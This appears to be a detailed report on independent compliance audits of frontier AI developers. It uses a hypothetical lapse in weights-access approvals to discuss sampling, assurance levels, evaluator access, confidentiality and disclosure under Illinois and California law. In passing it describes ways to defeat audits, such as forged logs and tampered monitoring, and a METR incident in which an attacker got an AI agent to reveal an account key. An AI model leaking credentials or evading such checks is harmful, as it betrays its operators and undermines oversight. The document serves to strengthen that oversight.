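The reviewer found 3 deviations in a random sample of 59 grants. Its best estimate of the deviation rate is therefore 5.1%, or about 61 grants over the year. The true figure could be quite different, because another random sample of 59 might have contained one deviation or six.

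The exact 95% interval for the deviation rate runs from about 1.1% to 14.1%. At the lower rate, a sample of this size would contain 3 or more deviations only 2.5% of the time. At the upper rate, it would contain 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Applied to all 1,200 grants, the interval means that between 13 and 170 probably lacked a second approver.

The low end of that range, 13 lapses, might be the work of one careless manager, but the high end, 170, would mean that staff routinely ignored the rule. Reporting only the 5.1% figure would hide this uncertainty, and writing "95% of sampled grants complied" would make the result sound like good news.

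The reviewer could narrow the range by checking more grants. A random sample of about 330 would estimate the rate to within roughly two percentage points, if the true rate is near 5%. At half an hour per grant, that would take 165 hours instead of 30.

If the log is searchable, the reviewer may be able to avoid sampling error altogether by using a short program to count the approvals for all 1,200 grants in minutes. The reviewer can then spend its 30 hours on questions a program can't easily answer, such as whether each engineer needed the weights and whether the approvers had read the request. A reviewer who samples 59 records by hand when the full log is available should have to explain why.

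Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single disastrous grant. If one of the 1,200 grants had gone to a thief, a sample of 59 would have a 4.9% chance of including it. The reviewer should therefore also check the riskiest grants, such as those for the newest model or to people who left soon afterwards. It has to report these separately, because adding hand-picked cases to the random sample would distort the estimated rate.

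### Who draws the sample, and from what list

The 5.1% estimate applies to all 1,200 grants only if each had the same chance of selection. If a manager picks the 59, the estimate does not hold, even if the manager is honest, because the easiest records to find are the ones that were filed properly, and those are also the most likely to have two approvals.

The reviewer should therefore pick the grants itself, using its own random numbers. It should also receive the records as soon as possible after naming the grants, so that nobody has time to collect missing approvals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes random sampling of logs among its safeguards against companies that disclose selectively.

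An incomplete list can distort the result as much as a biased selection. Suppose the developer compiled its list of 1,200 access grants from approval forms, and another 60 people received access without a form. If about 61 of the listed grants lacked an approver, the true total without one would be about 121 out of 1,260, or 9.6%. The reviewer would still report 5.1%, and neither a larger sample from the list nor a better random-number generator would reveal the mistake.

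To avoid this, the reviewer can start with the storage system's records of which accounts could access the weights during the year, then trace each account back to its approvals. That way, the review identifies accounts with no approval instead of missing them.

The list must also cover every place the weights are kept. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions of their models, sometimes including custom weights in a data centre that a customer controls. They call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. A reviewer can learn little about a research copy on a less protected server from a perfect record for the flagship model.

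### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of a report need to know how much checking supports its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which base the confidence an auditor may claim on the access it had. The cost figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several model versions, company statements, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
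| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Sloppy practice, favourable results picked from many, broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
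| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss the hypothetical developer's three gaps, since it largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor could find them if weights access was one of the areas it sampled. An auditor would need AAL-3 to be reasonably sure that the list of grants was complete, and AAL-4 to deal with a company that forged its logs and tampered with the systems meant to detect forgery.

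The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 looks too low for a compliance review. The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is about whether a model can help with cyberattacks, which is a model evaluation. In the AAL-2 example, the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is a finding about compliance. The paper also acknowledges that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

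The engrossed Illinois bill, an earlier text than the signed Act, requires a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls. To provide one, an auditor would probably have to check how those controls work in practice.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon, and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain. The embedded assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced share some features of AAL-2, including months of work and access to internal information. They do not clearly qualify as AAL-2, given their narrow questions and the reported limits on interviewing OpenAI's staff.

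The levels are useful because they require an auditor to disclose what it took on trust, but they are less helpful as a single label for a whole review. A reviewer might have complete access logs but only a written summary of the biological tests. Calling the entire review AAL-2 would then overstate the evidence on the biological tests. Assigning a level to each major commitment would be clumsier but more accurate.

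A level also doesn't show how many records the reviewer checked. With AAL-2 access to the log, one reviewer could sample 10 grants while another searched all 1,200. NIST's procedures for assessing the protection of sensitive government information handle this better because they let the customer set both the depth and the coverage of the work. Depth is roughly how closely the assessor examines each item, and coverage is how many items the assessor examines. A compliance report on an AI company should state both.

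The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be candidates to do these reviews. That doesn't make the levels wrong, but a buyer should ask what moving from one level to the next would add to its own review.

### When deeper access is worth its cost

Homewood and colleagues conclude that a broader set of sources strengthens a review but increases security risks and takes more effort to coordinate. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies under assessment, wants assessors to receive only "the minimum information necessary". The weights case shows why each position makes sense for some commitments.

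From the published framework, a reviewer can conclude only that a two-approver rule exists. With the access log and a few dozen more hours, the reviewer can conclude that staff broke the rule about 5% of the time, which is much more useful. Access to the model's weights would add nothing, because the weights don't show who approved access to them, and it would create another copy or another route for a thief.

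To check a promise to test for dangerous capabilities, a reviewer may need access to the model more than company records. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to answer questions about a pathogen even if it could answer them in detail. A reviewer who can test a version without safeguards can check whether the company's low score occurred because the model lacked the information or because it refused to answer. Approval records for the test would look the same in both cases.

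Expense is rarely a good reason to limit a reviewer to organisation charts. An AAL-2 engagement at $1 million would cost even the smallest company with an Illinois audit duty about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Staff time and the risk of leaks are more serious concerns. Giving a reviewer deep access on forty commitments at once would keep many of the company's safety and security staff answering questions, possibly while they should be testing a new model.

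Companies can reduce the burden by doing some of the work first. In American financial auditing, managers assess their own controls, and an outside auditor audits that assessment under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*. Similarly, the internal team that the White House accord requires could search all 1,200 grants, and the reviewer could repeat the search on the original log and examine a sample by hand. The reviewer must get the original log for this to work, because with only a spreadsheet from the internal team, it would have to take the company's word.

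Deeper access is not always worth its drawbacks, but the company should not decide how much access the reviewer needs. A manager who knows about a shortcut that the compliance forms don't show has every reason to call the forms sufficient. For each commitment, the reviewer should name the evidence that would reveal a breach and request only that. The reviewer doesn't need evidence that would look the same whether or not the company had kept its commitment.

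The reviewer must also be free to ask for more evidence when something looks wrong. It could not have known before the interviews that it needed the times of the approvals, so a fixed list of documents agreed in the first week would have omitted them and left the shortcut undetected.

### When the company refuses access

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, an Illinois auditor will be entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes under the law. The developer may control how the auditor views them. The term "reasonably necessary" is open to dispute, and the engrossed bill designates nobody to resolve disputes over it. The bill penalizes a developer that fails to have an audit performed, but it lists no separate penalty for withholding a record. In a voluntary review, the reviewer has only the rights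 in its contract.

Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation for such disputes, which a voluntary contract can easily include. If a company still refuses without a good reason, they want auditors to draw an "adverse inference", which means assuming that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. They compare this with what financial auditors do.

A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence normally qualifies their opinion or declines to give one, rather than concluding that the accounts are wrong. This approach is also fairer for AI reviews, because a developer may withhold a record when a customer's contract forbids sharing it or export controls prevent a foreign reviewer from seeing it. Treating every refusal as proof of a violation would produce false findings, but ignoring refusals would give companies a reason to hide their worst records. A finding of "could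 not determine" avoids both problems, provided that it appears next to the main conclusion and not in an appendix.

Before writing it, the reviewer should look for a substitute. If the problem is employees' privacy, the company can replace names in the log with codes, and the reviewer can still see whether two different people approved each grant. Refusing to provide even the coded log is much harder to excuse. A record that never existed is a different problem, because a company that promised to document its approvals and didn't has broken its promise.

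Suppose the developer had withheld 5 of the 59 sampled records, and the 3 deviations were among the other 54. The reviewer can calculate the deviation rate at both extremes, which is 5.1% (3 of 59) if all 5 withheld records were in order and 13.6% (8 of 59) if none were. It should not draw 5 replacements, because the developer may have withheld the originals for being bad. Reporting both rates shows readers how much the refusal matters and gives the developer a reason to produce the records if they are clean.

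The engrossed Illinois bill requires the report to describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. It does not expressly require a list of what the auditor asked for and didn't get, but a good report would include one, with the company's reason for each refusal and the conclusions it affects. For the weights case, the entry might read:

> We selected 59 grants at random from the company's list. The company gave us records for 54 and withheld 5, citing a customer contract. Three of the 54 had no second approver. Between 5% and 14% of the sample therefore broke the rule. The company also refused to show us which accounts could reach the weights, so we could not determine whether the list was complete.

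## Protecting secrets and staff while the reviewer works

To find the 3 missing approvals, the hypothetical developer's reviewer has to learn who can access the model weights, where the company stores them and how staff get around the rule. A thief would want the same information and could steal it from the reviewer instead of the company. The review can also fail if the engineers who know about the shortcut decide not to mention it.

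Measures that protect a company's secrets can put its staff at risk. An escort who stops the reviewer from photographing a screen also hears what each engineer tells the reviewer. A record of every file the reviewer opened helps trace a leak, but managers may also be able to use it to work out who tipped the reviewer off. It therefore matters who runs each of these measures.

### How secrets leak through a reviewer

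Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer may see details of suppliers, security systems and internal procedures that would help an attacker. They cite a 2021 study by Benaroch, which counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. The count covers third parties of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers cause such incidents.

The same paper attributes the Capital One breach to someone who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later exploited it. It cites no source for that account, so the case is poor evidence about reviewers unless court records support it.

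The two attacks on METR in 2026 are better evidence, because METR reviews frontier developers. METR (2026) reports that in March one of its researchers was running an AI-written app on a personal cloud server that also held a key to METR's account for public models. A bug silently disabled the app's login check. An attacker found the server, got an AI agent on it to reveal the key, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing. The account also had no spending limit, because the models' developer had donated the credits.

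In May, a bug in a public METR website made it possible to query unpublished evaluation data. The database should have contained only results from non-sensitive models, but it accidentally included some sensitive outputs. An independent security researcher reported the bug. Attackers had probed the same part of the site, though METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

The researcher in the March incident had no access to developers' secrets, which limited the damage to stolen credits. In May the barrier around sensitive data failed because some of the data was outside it. A developer should therefore ask a prospective reviewer how it checks both who can log in and where sensitive data has ended up.

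Reviewers can also leak secrets by talking. METR's confidentiality policy warns staff about meeting titles on room displays, poor soundproofing and bets on prediction markets (METR, 2026). It also tells them not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, since refusing to answer the next time would suggest that it has access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that it works in a research centre shared with some AI lab staff, which makes careless conversation a bigger risk.

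A review can also improve security. A thief could use the shortcut in the weights case, and the company can close it only once somebody reports it. Homewood and colleagues think such benefits may outweigh the risks, which is plausible if the reviewer handles the material carefully.

### The protections and what they cost the review

Vetting comes before any access. Homewood and colleagues suggest checking reviewers much as a company checks new employees. METR already does background and reference checks on the people it hires, and trains them with mock questioning. Vetting takes time, and a company that has to hire an auditor by December 31 has little of it. Vetting also gives the company an excuse to reject a reviewer who seems too inquisitive, so the two sides should agree on the grounds for rejection in advance.

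The confidentiality contract sets out what the reviewer may not repeat, for how long, and with what exceptions. Without exceptions, a reviewer who found that managers had falsified the access log might be unable to tell a regulator. The reviewer should at least be free to report to the board, answer lawful demands from the authorities, and say that the company withheld something. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

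Separating roles limits how much any one reviewer can leak. At METR, only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers, and staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". In the weights case, one person could read the access log and another the incident reports, but then nobody might notice that one of the 3 grants came a day before an incident. So at least one lead reviewer needs to see everything and should have the strictest vetting.

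Having the reviewer read documents on site keeps them in the building. Homewood and colleagues mention document review rooms, escorts, and checking equipment in and out. Working on site is slower, because a reviewer in a closed room can't easily consult a colleague or use their own software. If the reviewer works on a company laptop, the company may also be able to read the reviewer's draft conclusions. The European Commission can order a provider to stop logging what evaluators do, but a private reviewer would have to negotiate for that.

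A log of the files the reviewer opens narrows down the suspects if a secret later leaks, and may clear the reviewer. But a manager who can read the log during the review will see which grants the reviewer is looking at and can prepare an explanation. The security team would normally keep such a log, but in the weights case the head of security is responsible for the rule under review. An outside firm could hold the log instead and open it only after a suspected leak.

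For very sensitive systems, the reviewer may not need a login at all. It can write a query and watch an employee run it. A query could count how many of the 1,200 grants lack a second approver without the reviewer ever holding a copy of the log. The danger is that the employee runs it on an incomplete or edited copy, so the reviewer should compare the answer with what it already knows:

- The results must include the 3 deviations from the random sample.
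- The total should be plausible given that sample, which suggested between 13 and 170 deviations.
- If the query covers the day of the walkthrough, it should also return the request that the system accepted with one approval.

These checks catch mistakes better than fraud, because a careful forger would leave the known cases in place.

Written answers expose even less. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. This is quick and fairly safe, but the reviewer has only the company's word as evidence, and METR could not publish the responses at the time.

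If the reviewer destroys their notes after the review, an attacker can't steal them later, but nobody can recheck the work. That includes a regulator that inspects reviewers, as the PCAOB does in financial auditing. An earlier version of California's AB 1405, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, would have made auditors keep the documents supporting their result for at least ten years.

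One compromise is for the company to keep the file in a sealed archive while the reviewer keeps a hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the contents. The hash would expose tampering but could not restore a deleted file, so an outside custodian should hold an encrypted copy if a dispute seems likely.

Few records need every protection. For the hypothetical developer, a sensible arrangement might be:

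| Material | How the reviewer sees it | What the reviewer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Approval records for the 59 grants | Copies with codes in place of names | The copies and its notes |
| Full access log | Queries that an employee runs under observation | The queries and their results |
| Settings of the weights storage system | On site, on a company computer | Notes without passwords or network addresses |
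| Answers from a biological-weapons test | On site, by one vetted specialist | Scores and reasons, but no transcripts |
| Model weights | Not at all | Nothing |

### Where Illinois lets a company draw the line

The signed text from the Illinois General Assembly gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but lets the developer impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. For example, the developer can limit note-taking, limit the copying, keeping or removal of materials, require review on its premises, and require confidentiality. The list is open-ended, so the developer can add other protocols.

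The access clause covers "materials" and doesn't mention interviews. An auditor could argue that it needs interviews anyway, because its report has to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how the company has empowered the senior staff responsible. That is a good argument, but the auditor would be safer with a right to interviews in its contract.

The Act doesn't say when a protocol goes too far, but the auditor's other duties suggest a test. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, explain its methods and describe any material deviations. A protocol that prevents any of this has become obstruction, whatever reason the company gives for it. The same kind of restriction can fall on either side of the line:

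| Restriction | Reasonable protection | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | The auditor may not write down passwords | The auditor may not write down grant numbers, so it can't identify the 3 failures |
| Copying | The log stays on the company's computers | The company shows the log only as page images that nobody can sort or search |
| On-site review | The auditor works in a monitored room during office hours | The room is open for two hours a week |
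| Confidentiality | The auditor may not describe the storage system's defences | The auditor may not report that the company withheld a record |

Slow access is the easiest kind of obstruction to present as caution. If the reviewer had two hours a week in the reading room, the 30 hours of work on the 59 grants would take 15 weeks. The larger sample of 330 would take more than a year and a half, which is too long for an annual audit.

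An auditor who faces such a restriction should record it the same day, noting what it asked for, who refused, the reason they gave and which test it could not complete. It should then propose a less intrusive protocol in writing. If, for example, the auditor offers to write down grant numbers without names and the company still refuses, security is no longer a convincing explanation. The report should include these entries next to the description of the audit's methods.

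Obstruction carries no separate penalty, but a developer that fails to have an audit performed as the Act requires can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, and could argue that an audit without the promised access doesn't count. No court has tested this argument, and a company with over $500 million in revenue could afford the fine. An auditor probably has more influence by refusing to sign the report, because the company can't publish a compliant report without that signature.

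A ban on keeping notes would also weaken the state's oversight. The Act exempts an auditor's notes and working papers from freedom of information requests if the state receives them, so an auditor could give them to the state without making them public. The auditor couldn't do this if the company had made them leave all their notes and papers behind.

### Confidentiality under California's AB 1405

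California considered making confidentiality a legal duty for AI auditors. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a 2025 version of AB 1405 let an auditor disclose a client's confidential information only with written permission or in certain situations. These included complying with an enforceable subpoena or summons, defending itself in a case brought by the client, and answering an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator. An auditor could also share information with another auditor as part of a sale or merger of its practice, if both signed a non-disclosure agreement.

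The exception for official inquiries let an auditor answer a regulator's questions, but not approach the regulator first. An auditor who discovered that a client had concealed a theft of model weights might therefore have had to wait for a regulator to ask before disclosing it.

The official summary of the enacted law, which CalMatters reproduces, no longer mentions the confidentiality rule or its exceptions, and instead lists duties of independence, objectivity and integrity. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on AB 1405 to protect its secrets, and both sides should write a confidentiality duty and its exceptions into their contract. The 2025 exceptions are a reasonable starting point, but the contract should also give the reviewer a right to report serious danger to the authorities without waiting for an inquiry.

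The enacted law bars a registered auditor from preventing certain kinds of whistleblowing by an employee, or retaliating for it. A developer's contract probably can't require a reviewer to silence its own staff completely, because a reviewer that complied could lose its registration.

### Why employees keep quiet, and what helps

Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by staff among the practical obstacles to a review. An engineer who admits to granting access with only one approval may expect a reprimand, and coworkers may keep quiet out of loyalty. Others may be willing to talk but unsure whether their employment contracts allow it.

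In the weights case, two engineers described the shortcut in interviews, which they would have been less likely to do with the head of security in the room. The reviewer should therefore choose whom to interview and see each person alone. Company lawyers may worry that an engineer will reveal a trade secret, but a short list of topics to avoid, such as model architecture, would address most of that concern.

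A private interview doesn't protect a source much if the report gives them away. If only two engineers handle access grants at night, the words "an engineer told us" point to one of them. Interviewing everyone on the team for about the same length of time makes it harder to guess who talked. The reviewer can also treat what it hears as a lead and cite only records in the report. In this example, the times in the access log would prove that approvals came late, without anyone's testimony.

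Some people will only speak anonymously. The Illinois Act requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for reports of serious danger or violations of the Act. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in them. These reports go to the company, so the reviewer should ask to read them with identifying details removed, or open its own channel. Anonymous tips are hard to follow up, but the reviewer can check a specific one, such as "check the grants from the weekend of March 14", without knowing who sent it.

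Whistleblower law gives more certain protection to staff who go to the authorities than to those who talk to an auditor. The Illinois Act protects "covered employees" who report to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. The California Legislature's summary of SB 53 gives a similar list, and neither list includes an outside auditor. The Illinois definition also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An administrator who only processes access requests might not qualify, though the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies.

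The company can fill this gap itself. Before the review starts, it can promise staff in writing that they may speak to the reviewer despite any confidentiality agreement, that it won't punish them for doing so, and that it won't ask the reviewer who said what. Contractors and former employees should get the same promises, since someone who left because of the shortcut may be the best witness.

Deciding whether to forgive people who admit breaking a rule is harder. An engineer who skipped an approval because a colleague was asleep could reasonably get an amnesty, since the company learns about a fault in its system. The amnesty shouldn't extend to theft or falsified records.

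### Anthropic's terms for independent evaluators

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, 2026, relies less on locked rooms than on trust. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. The main terms appear in a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*:

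- METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.
- METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures.
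- METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they hide.

These terms increase the risk of leaks but give the reviewer a much better view of how the company works. They also partly address self-censorship, because employees who are encouraged by the company to talk don't have to wonder whether they're allowed to. Employees who have made a mistake would still want a promise about the consequences of admitting it.

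The narrow redaction categories don't necessarily apply to everything METR publishes about Anthropic. For its November 5 assessment, METR reported that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Readers of an evaluator's report therefore need to know which terms governed that work.

A month before the announcement, SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but METR has an agreement rather than the legal authority those supervisors have. Giving up the veto makes it harder for Anthropic to suppress a critical report, but it could presumably still end METR's access before the next one.

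*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026), published in Just Security a week after the announcement, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Just Security's introduction to the article says that a meaningful, viable, effective and transparent evaluation system needs more work. Anthropic had conceded part of this in September, when it acknowledged the lack of standards for embedded evaluators.

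Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeating a test depends on records kept after the evaluator's visit, so rules on keeping notes matter even when evaluators have broad access. A developer could also promise its evaluators several months' notice before ending their access, and let them publish their own account of why it ended.

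## What may be disclosed, and to whom

The hypothetical developer's reviewer found that 3 of the 59 sampled grants of access to the model weights had no second approver. Other people will learn this only if a law or contract requires disclosure, or if the company chooses to tell them. The White House accord doesn't require publication, so all six signers could hire auditors and never release a finding.

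### From silence to a full report

Homewood and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure, from none to a detailed report. A company can also give different readers different versions.

| What the company discloses | What outsiders can infer | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, or the worst if they expected a review | Getting no credit for a good result |
| A statement that a review took place | That an outsider looked, but not what the outsider found, unless the statement gives the result | Speculation, and questions from government |
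| A summary | The main result and roughly how the reviewer reached it | Bad publicity, and accusations of cherry-picking |
| A detailed report with planned fixes | Which commitments the company broke, how often, and what it will do about them | Leaked secrets, lawsuits, and suspicion about every redaction |
| Different versions for different readers | As much as their own version contains | Leaks of the fuller versions, and doubts about what the shorter ones omit |

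Keeping a review secret has some advantages. Managers and staff may talk more freely if the results will stay private, and thieves can't easily target a reviewer whose name they don't know. But a secret review gives outsiders no reason to trust the company.

Technology companies usually disclose a little more about their security. A company that has had a SOC 2 examination of its controls typically advertises the fact but shows the report only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. A bank considering the service can sign one and read which controls the accountants tested and which tests failed. The public cannot tell from the advertisement whether any tests failed, because a SOC 2 report can list failed tests and still reach a favourable conclusion.

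This works reasonably well when the customers are the people with the most to lose. It would work less well for frontier AI, because a stolen model could harm people who have never bought anything from the developer and have no way to ask for the report.

Nuclear operators disclose even less. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) organises reviews of power plants by people from other plants, and keeps the discussions and results confidential. Engineers can therefore admit faults to the reviewers without seeing them reported in the press. An operator can still announce that a review took place, as Finland's TVO did in 2012.

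WANO's secrecy is easier to accept because nuclear plants also have government inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each U.S. plant, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on reviewers who work inside AI companies. No American AI developer has resident government inspectors, so a confidential review might be the only outside check on its conduct.

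If a company waits for the result before deciding what to disclose, outsiders have reason to suspect that an unpublished result is bad. Suppose that 70% of reviews are clean, and that companies publish 90% of clean results but only 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 reviews, 7 clean results and 24 bad ones would stay private, so an unpublished result would be bad 77% of the time. These numbers are invented, but an unpublished result is more likely than average to be bad whenever companies publish clean results more readily than bad ones. A company can avoid this suspicion by announcing before the review what it will publish and when.

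Under Homewood and colleagues' minimalist option, the company acknowledges the review and decides afterwards whether to disclose the result, which invites this problem. Under their more ambitious option, the company publishes the overall result and gives a summary to business customers, industry bodies and government. Under the comprehensive option, it publishes the summary and gives those groups a fuller report in confidence. They consider the first two options realistic for a leading company's first review. That seems too modest, because writing a summary takes little extra work once the review is done.

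A detailed report can also list planned fixes. If the developer promises that by March 1 its software will refuse any request that has only one approval, readers can check the next report for that change. But lawyers and managers may take months to approve the text, and by then the finding may be out of date.

### What Illinois will require

From 2028, the largest developers will lose most of this choice. The Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly sets out these steps:

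1. **The auditor writes the report.** Besides judging whether the company substantially complied, it must explain any material deviation and include any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess internal controls in detail, describe the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed, list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature.
2. **The company makes redactions.** It may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law.
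3. **The company justifies the redactions.** The published version must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows.
4. **The company publishes the result.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must put a high-level summary and the redacted report on its website. It must also send the redacted report to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency.
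5. **The company keeps the full report.** It must do so for as long as a frontier model is in deployment, plus five years.
6. **The state keeps certain papers private.** If officials hold an unredacted report or the auditor's working papers, nobody can obtain them with a freedom-of-information request.

The 30 days start when the company receives the report, and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish it. A company could spend months commenting on drafts before the clock starts. The contract should therefore include a delivery date and limit the time for comments.

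The permitted reasons for redaction are narrower than the reasons for restricting what an auditor does on site. A developer can limit note-taking to protect "confidential business information", but the redaction clause does not include that phrase. Commercially awkward facts, such as what the developer pays for its access software, must stay in the report unless they qualify as trade secrets or another ground applies. The hypothetical developer could probably redact the name of its storage system for cybersecurity reasons, but it would have difficulty showing that it needed to redact the number 3.

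These limits will be hard to enforce. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says developers have discretion over redactions. The attorney general can sue over a report that breaks the rules, but would first have to judge the redacted passages from the company's own description of them.

Lawyers also differ slightly on how long a developer must keep the full copy. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it is the life of the model plus five years. DLA Piper says it is as long as the developer deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper's reading fits better because the audit covers a company, not one model. A cautious developer would keep every audit report until five years after it stops deploying any frontier models.

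### What the state doesn't get to see

Illinois officials receive the same redacted report as the public. They can ask for access to the auditor's report, but the Act applies the same redaction rules to that request, so no official has a clear right to see the unredacted version. The freedom-of-information clause nevertheless exempts "any unredacted version" in officials' possession from disclosure.

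DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and Levi and colleagues all describe the state's copy as redacted. The law firm Cooley writes only that the developer must provide "the audit report" to the state, which could lead a client to think officials receive it unredacted. This is probably shorthand, since the Act's wording on this point is clear.

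The exemption could still be useful. A developer might hand over the full report voluntarily, a whistleblower might give the state a copy, or the attorney general might obtain one during a lawsuit. In each case, the exemption would stop a journalist or a rival from getting the report by requesting it from the state.

Officials can also argue that they should see more of the report. The Act allows only redactions that are "necessary" to protect something, and hiding a passage from the attorney general is harder to justify as necessary if the state can keep it confidential. No court has considered this argument, and a developer could answer that state computers get hacked too. A developer that wants a good relationship with the regulator could avoid the dispute by letting officials read the full report on its own premises.

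Brundage and colleagues suggest a more sensible arrangement, in which outsiders would get a redacted or summarised report, while employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted one. Another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach similar conclusions. Illinois officials can't check an audit that way if the passages they need are missing.

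Giving officials fuller access would not guarantee that the public learns more, because governments also withhold findings. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it tests, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. A requirement that the company publish, as in Illinois, at least doesn't depend on who is in government.

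### One finding for four readers

The reviewer can report the finding on access to model weights in several ways. In these examples, the company has promised to change its software by March 1 but has not yet done so. The board needs enough detail to have the fault corrected:

> We drew 59 of the year's 1,200 access grants at random. Three had no second approver, which suggests that between 13 and 170 of the 1,200 lacked one. The access software accepts a request with a single approval. When the second approver is asleep, staff open the access anyway and collect the approval the next morning. We consider this a material deviation. Annex A lists the three grants and every late approval in the sample. The software should refuse any request without two approvals. The head of security is responsible for the rule, so somebody else should confirm the fix.

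A regulator needs to judge how serious the failure was and whether the reviewer did the work properly:

> We drew 59 of the year's 1,200 grants at random from the access log. Three had no second approver (5.1%, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 14.1%). The software did not enforce the rule, and some approvals came after access had begun. We consider this a material deviation. We did not investigate whether anyone copied the weights. The company has promised to change the software by March 1, and we will test the change. Officials can inspect the list of affected grants at the company's office.

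A business customer may have paid for its own version of the model, and will want to know whether the finding applies to it:

> The company did not fully follow its rule that two people approve every grant of access to its model weights. Three of the 59 grants we sampled had only one approver, and the share for the whole year was probably between 1% and 14%. We tested access only to the company's own models, so we can't tell you whether it followed the rule for a version customised for you. You can ask the company who had access to yours. It has promised to correct the fault by March 1.

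The public version can be almost as informative:

> The company broke its rule that two people must approve every grant of access to its model weights. In a random sample of 59 of the year's 1,200 grants, 3 had only one approver. The rate over the year was probably between 1% and 14%. We did not test access to versions customised for customers or investigate whether anyone stole the weights. The company has promised to correct the fault by March 1, and we will report whether it does. We have left out how staff got around the rule because a thief could use that information.

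The customer version adds little to the public version because it may go to hundreds of companies, and a confidentiality agreement with that many signatories is weak protection for secrets.

These are the details that require a decision:

| Detail | How an attacker could use it | What readers would get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Names of approvers and storage systems | To choose whom to deceive and what to attack | Very little |
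| When staff use the shortcut | To time a false request | Very little |
| The software accepts one approval | To get in with one stolen account instead of two | They might blame forgetful staff for a fault in the software |
| 3 failures out of 59 | To guess that the software doesn't enforce the rule | They couldn't tell whether the failure was serious |
| The range of 1% to 14% | Hardly at all | They might treat 5.1% as exact |
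| What the reviewer didn't test | To look for weaknesses there | They might assume the review covered everything |

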